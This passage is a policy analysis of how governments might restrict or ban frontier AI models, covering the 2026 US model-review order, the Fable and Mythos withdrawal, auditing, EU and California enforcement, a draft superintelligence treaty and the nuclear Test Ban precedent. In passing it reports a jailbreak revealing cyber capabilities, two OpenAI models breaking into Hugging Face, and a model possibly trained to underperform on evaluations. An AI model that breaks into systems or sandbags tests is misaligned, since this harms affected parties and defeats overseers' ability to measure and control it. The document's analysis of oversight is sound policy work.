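Under the June executive order, developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Officials use classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and work with the developer to choose trusted partners for early access. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release around 8 July.

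Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events turned voluntary testing into licensing in practice. The strongest support is Kessler's statement to the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, and it described the limited release as a short-term step, but it would have found it hard to refuse just after the government had shut down its main competitor's best models.

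The administration reportedly finished the details of the framework in early August but did not publish them. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. Conner's main worry is favouritism. Under secret rules, a president could delay one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which his family had invested, and outsiders could not compare the two decisions.

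Officials have a good reason to keep some criteria secret, since developers could otherwise train their models around the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the benchmarks classified but using a public compute or capability screen to tell developers whether officials will review their model. A public screen would not reveal how to pass the review, and would make it harder for officials to choose targets for reasons other than compute or capability.

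### Could the restriction have lasted?

Critics argued that the restriction could not have lasted, because users could turn to similar models elsewhere. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that inspectors can trace by serial number. The shutdown is evidence against this second claim, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and both models were off by midnight. But Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. With several months to prepare, it could perhaps have checked identity documents, as banks do, and reopened the models to Americans.

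How much restricting a model achieves depends on which other models attackers can still use. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable, withdrawing Fable hardly reduced the danger. But Anthropic's comparison covered only the technique it had reviewed, not everything Mythos could do without safeguards. The case for keeping Mythos from hostile governments was therefore stronger than that for withdrawing Fable from the public.

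Even for Mythos, the benefit would have been temporary. By September, OpenAI had a model it rated at its highest level for cyber capability. If open-weight models trail the frontier by six to seven months on hacking, as Barry estimates, one comparable to Mythos 5 would appear around the turn of the year. That delay could help companies repair their software if they had access to Mythos in the meantime. The arrangement of 26 June gave some of them that access.

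A longer restriction would also have had commercial costs. War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable pause pushes developers and governments towards Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. The five senators made a similar argument, noting that the share price of a Chinese AI lab on the Entity List roughly doubled after the shutdown. The rise shows only what investors expected, and 18 days was too short to see whether many customers would switch.

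The episode therefore didn't really test the critics' prediction. The government lifted the controls after negotiating with Anthropic, and cited a new assessment of the risks rather than the availability of other models. To apply a consistent rule against the ability that Anthropic says the jailbreak revealed, the government would also have had to restrict GPT-5.5 and any other model that could find the same flaws. That would have taken away tools that security teams were using every day to protect their systems.

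## Who would inspect AI developers, and what would make a ban binding?

A capability ban needs inspectors who can determine what a model can do, and an authority with the legal power to act on their findings. US officials restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 without publishing test results. The European Union has had the power to take a model off its market since August 2026, but no regulator has yet withdrawn one for scoring above a published limit.

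### What an inspector needs to see

An inspector who can use only the public version of a model will miss any abilities that its refusals hide. The inspector needs a copy without refusals or filters, and permission to fine-tune it or to watch the developer's staff do so. A ban on making or holding a model also covers models that a company keeps for its own use, which outsiders may not know exist.

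Inspectors can learn things from a developer's records and staff that tests miss. If a model does badly on a virology exam, training records may show that the developer trained it to do badly on such questions. Chip-use logs can reveal a training run that the developer never declared. Staff often know which results the developer left out of its report, and how much more its best engineers can get out of a model than the official testers did.

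In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving private auditors similar access, including to model internals, records of how a company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. They want auditors to examine the whole company because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

This access creates a risk, because anyone who steals the weights from an inspector has the forbidden capability. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise records too sensitive to share. The auditors would then have to trust that system, which would be difficult if the company had built it.

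### Four kinds of inspector

| Inspector | Access | Independence | Who decides what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Potentially everything | Very little, since the company pays them and can dismiss them | The company, within the limits of disclosure laws |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the contract allows, often for days or weeks | Partial, since the company usually chooses them | Usually a matter for negotiation with the company |
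| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's, for as long as they stay | Depends on who employs them and for how long | Depends on the contract or the law that places them there |
| Government institutes | Voluntary in the United States and Britain, compulsory under EU law | Independent of the company, but not always of politicians | The government, which may keep results secret |

Company self-reports are cheap and come from the people who know the models best, but a regulator may learn only what the company chooses to reveal. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The EU's AI Office now runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers,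 which should make it less dependent on companies' announcements.

Outside auditors can only partly check what a company reports. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private material and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think neither the third level nor the fourth is feasible yet.

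That is a serious limitation for a capability ban, because a company that could lose its main product has a much stronger motive to mislead an auditor than one that only wants a good report. Audits at today's level would catch carelessness and some exaggeration, but a determined developer could probably hide a model or a bad result from them.

Another difficulty is that developers who choose and pay their own auditors can look for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of listed American companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several co-authors work at organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have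 relevant experience but also an interest in the growth of auditing. A regulator could deal with the payment problem more directly by choosing the auditor and billing the developer.

Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make a finding misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under a ban, a model's clearance could expire when its developer trained it further or gave it powerful new tools.

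Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei's proposed law would place inside companies, would notice such changes sooner because they could watch employees use a new model from its first day instead of waiting for a scheduled test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and rotates them so that they don't become too close to the staff. AI evaluators would be even more tempted to become close to the staff, since the company they inspect may also be the most attractive employer in their field. Permanent access doesn't guarantee publication either, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of its most informative evidence.

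Government institutes can use classified information, for example about nuclear weapons, that private auditors can't see. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with developers to test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A company can decline to sign such an agreement. The institute may also be vulnerable to political pressure. One director, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days, according to Axios.

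Secrecy makes such pressure harder to detect. In August, the White House decided not to publish its framework for reviewing models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). An institute could at least publish each result and the reasons for its decision.

### What the law can do now

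| Measure | Who enforces it | Penalty | Could it stop a model for its capability alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and removal from the EU market | Possibly, if the Commission can show that removal is necessary |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
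| White House Accord | Nobody | None | No |

#### The European Union

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

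The Commission would normally begin by demanding documents. If these are not enough, or if its panel of scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model directly, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. Draft procedural rules would also let inspectors examine model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

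A company can't avoid a penalty by refusing to cooperate. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists refusing access and supplying misleading information as separate grounds for a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore have to pay up to €600 million. The company has a right to a hearing before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

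*Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request can face the same fines. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could use these powers "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

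A model's capability is enough to bring it under closer supervision, but probably not enough to have it withdrawn. The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, so to have a model withdrawn it would have to connect the capability to a likely harm. The developer could reply that its filters prevent the harm. It could also offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission may make binding before closing the case. A model that can help a novice build a weapon might therefore stay on sale if it reliably refuses to do so.

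The power to withdraw a model from the market would not necessarily stop a company from training the same model in another country and using it there for its own research.

The AI Office has used its powers cautiously so far. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission still calls informal technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice".

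#### California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It lets the attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes false statements about its risks, or doesn't follow its own framework. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue.

None of these duties forbids a capability. A developer could publish a report stating that its model can replicate without human help and still release the model legally, if it followed every step in its framework. The law does make such a report more trustworthy, because lying in it is an offence punishable by a fine. That would help an inspector enforce a ban if another law contained one.

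#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the other three layers. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, but the accord sets no capability level at which a company must stop.

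Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force overseeing the accord has no statutory authority.

The original text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in early December to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. They set no date for the auditors to finish. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

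The accord may still be useful as preparation for legislation. According to its text, its measures could later become law. If Congress passed a ban, the auditors would already know the companies. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

### Promises that companies can change

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the change. The law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore raise a threshold before its next model crosses the old one.

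One reasonable argument for dropping such a promise is that a company that stops alone may just send its customers to less careful rivals. This also suggests that a ban must bind all the leading developers at once, with thresholds that none of them can change.

On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, an insurance industry publication, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

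If the plaintiffs won, a judge could order a halt without waiting for a legislature. But California generally requires private plaintiffs in such cases to show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe. The judge would also have to define which models the order covered, and would have no staff to test them. Even if the suit failed, it might force companies to hand over internal documents if it survived the early stages.

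### A draft treaty on superintelligence

A national ban can't bind developers in countries without one. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty to address this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards AI smarter than humans at every mental task, possibly for decades.

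The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

Verification would start with governments tracing existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and tracking new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later take over some of this work by showing whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one.

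A short calculation shows what the limit of 16 chips would achieve. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the largest unmonitored cluster performs 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second:

10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

10²² / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18 days

Someone cheating with one such cluster could therefore pass the lower threshold in under three weeks but would need years to reach the prohibited level. Linking several hidden clusters could shorten that time, so inspectors would still have to look for them.

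#### Why the treaty limits compute and research

Scher and colleagues chose compute because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Rivals would find it much harder to agree on a treaty based on measured capability. China would have to let American testers use its best unreleased models without safeguards, or rely on its own test results to persuade Washington. Each side would suspect the other of testing badly on purpose. Testing would also come too late to stop the training run that produced the model.

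A limit on compute alone would not be enough. If training methods kept improving at the rate Patel and Han measured, nearly a factor of two a year, then in five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that takes over 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better training algorithms and on anything that would make verification harder. It would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

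Research is harder to inspect than chips, since a researcher can have an idea anywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Governments would have to keep track of scientists because of what they know, which many people would find hard to accept even as protection against a real danger.

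Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. They thought it would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in AI would make it less effective. A year later, some of those advances have happened. The models people could keep using under the agreement are far more capable than those of November 2025, and may be able to help with forbidden research. The methods for catching secret violations would not stop a country that broke the agreement openly. Against such a country, the coalition would rely on sanctions, export controls and, if those failed, action to disrupt the project.

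### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries argued for sixteen years over this limit, which each could measure only from a distance. Neither ratified the treaty at first, though both said they would observe the limit from 1976.

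Each country estimated the size of the other's explosions from the seismic waves they produced. The magnitude *m* of these waves rises with the logarithm of the yield *Y*, in kilotons:

m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

Here *b* is roughly 0.8, and *a* depends on the rock at the test site. An error of 0.2 in magnitude therefore makes the estimated yield wrong by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.8) ≈ 1.8. Early estimates were typically uncertain by a factor of two, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons.

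The value of *a* caused the worst dispute. Hot rock deep beneath the American site in Nevada absorbs seismic waves, while the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carries them well. The same bomb therefore produced a stronger signal in Kazakhstan, so a formula based on Nevada overestimated the size of Soviet tests. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Many seismologists replied that officials had not corrected enough for the geology. The CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet tests in 1986, and in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the pattern of tests consistent with the limit.

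On-site measurement largely settled the matter. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The American team placed a cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and the team calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. Seismologists could also use these explosions, whose yields were now known, to correct their formulas. In June 1990, the two governments signed a protocol allowing such measurements for planned tests above 50 kilotons. Both ratified the treaty that year, and it took effect in December.

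An inspector testing an AI model from outside has a problem similar to the seismologists'. More measurements from abroad would have reduced their random error but not corrected their mistake about the rock. Similarly, repeating a weak prompt doesn't close the elicitation gap. Both problems require access to the site. The two governments had also agreed in 1974 that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, so a single doubtful reading did not have to end the treaty. A capability ban would need a similar allowance for borderline scores.

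The comparison is less encouraging in other ways. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect a large nuclear explosion, but not a training run. Capability, unlike yield, is not a single physical quantity. The precedent is also weaker than the ratification suggests, because American scientists never got to use the new measurement rights at a Soviet test. The Soviet Union carried out its last one in October 1990.

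### Secret projects and national rivalry

Critics of any AI ban argue that governments would sign it and then cheat, because the winner of the AI race would gain so much. The Soviet Union's record on biological weapons gives this argument some support. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for well over a decade, even though thousands of scientists worked on it. A small pool of experts therefore doesn't guarantee that one of them will reveal a violation.

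Supporters reply that few organisations can train a frontier model, and that they all depend on the same scarce chips. This is true of the largest runs, but a dangerous project might be smaller. About 2,900 H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost about $90 million, which many governments could afford. They would need around four megawatts of electricity, no more than an ordinary data centre or factory, so the building would be hard to spot by satellite. The treaty would therefore depend on knowing where the chips had gone, which gets harder every year that manufacturers sell millions more without tracking them.

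A better answer to the worry about rivalry is that there are only a few leading developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, but if China stopped too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The two governments could therefore give inspections time to begin and other countries time to join. They could do much less about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

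Rivals sometimes accept limits when each can check on the other, as the Test Ban shows. Verification has to expose cheating before the cheat gains a decisive advantage, but it doesn't have to make cheating impossible. A single nuclear test somewhat above 150 kilotons would have changed little. A secret AI project might gain far more from one successful violation, especially if its first model could speed up work on the next. This is a good reason to set the limit on training well below the level that governments fear, so that inspectors have time to find a violation.

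Sanctions and a cut-off of chips might be enough against a small country that broke the ban. If the violator were China or the United States, the other could threaten to disrupt the banned project, but attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. The threat would be most believable if both governments thought that letting the project continue was more dangerous than an attack.
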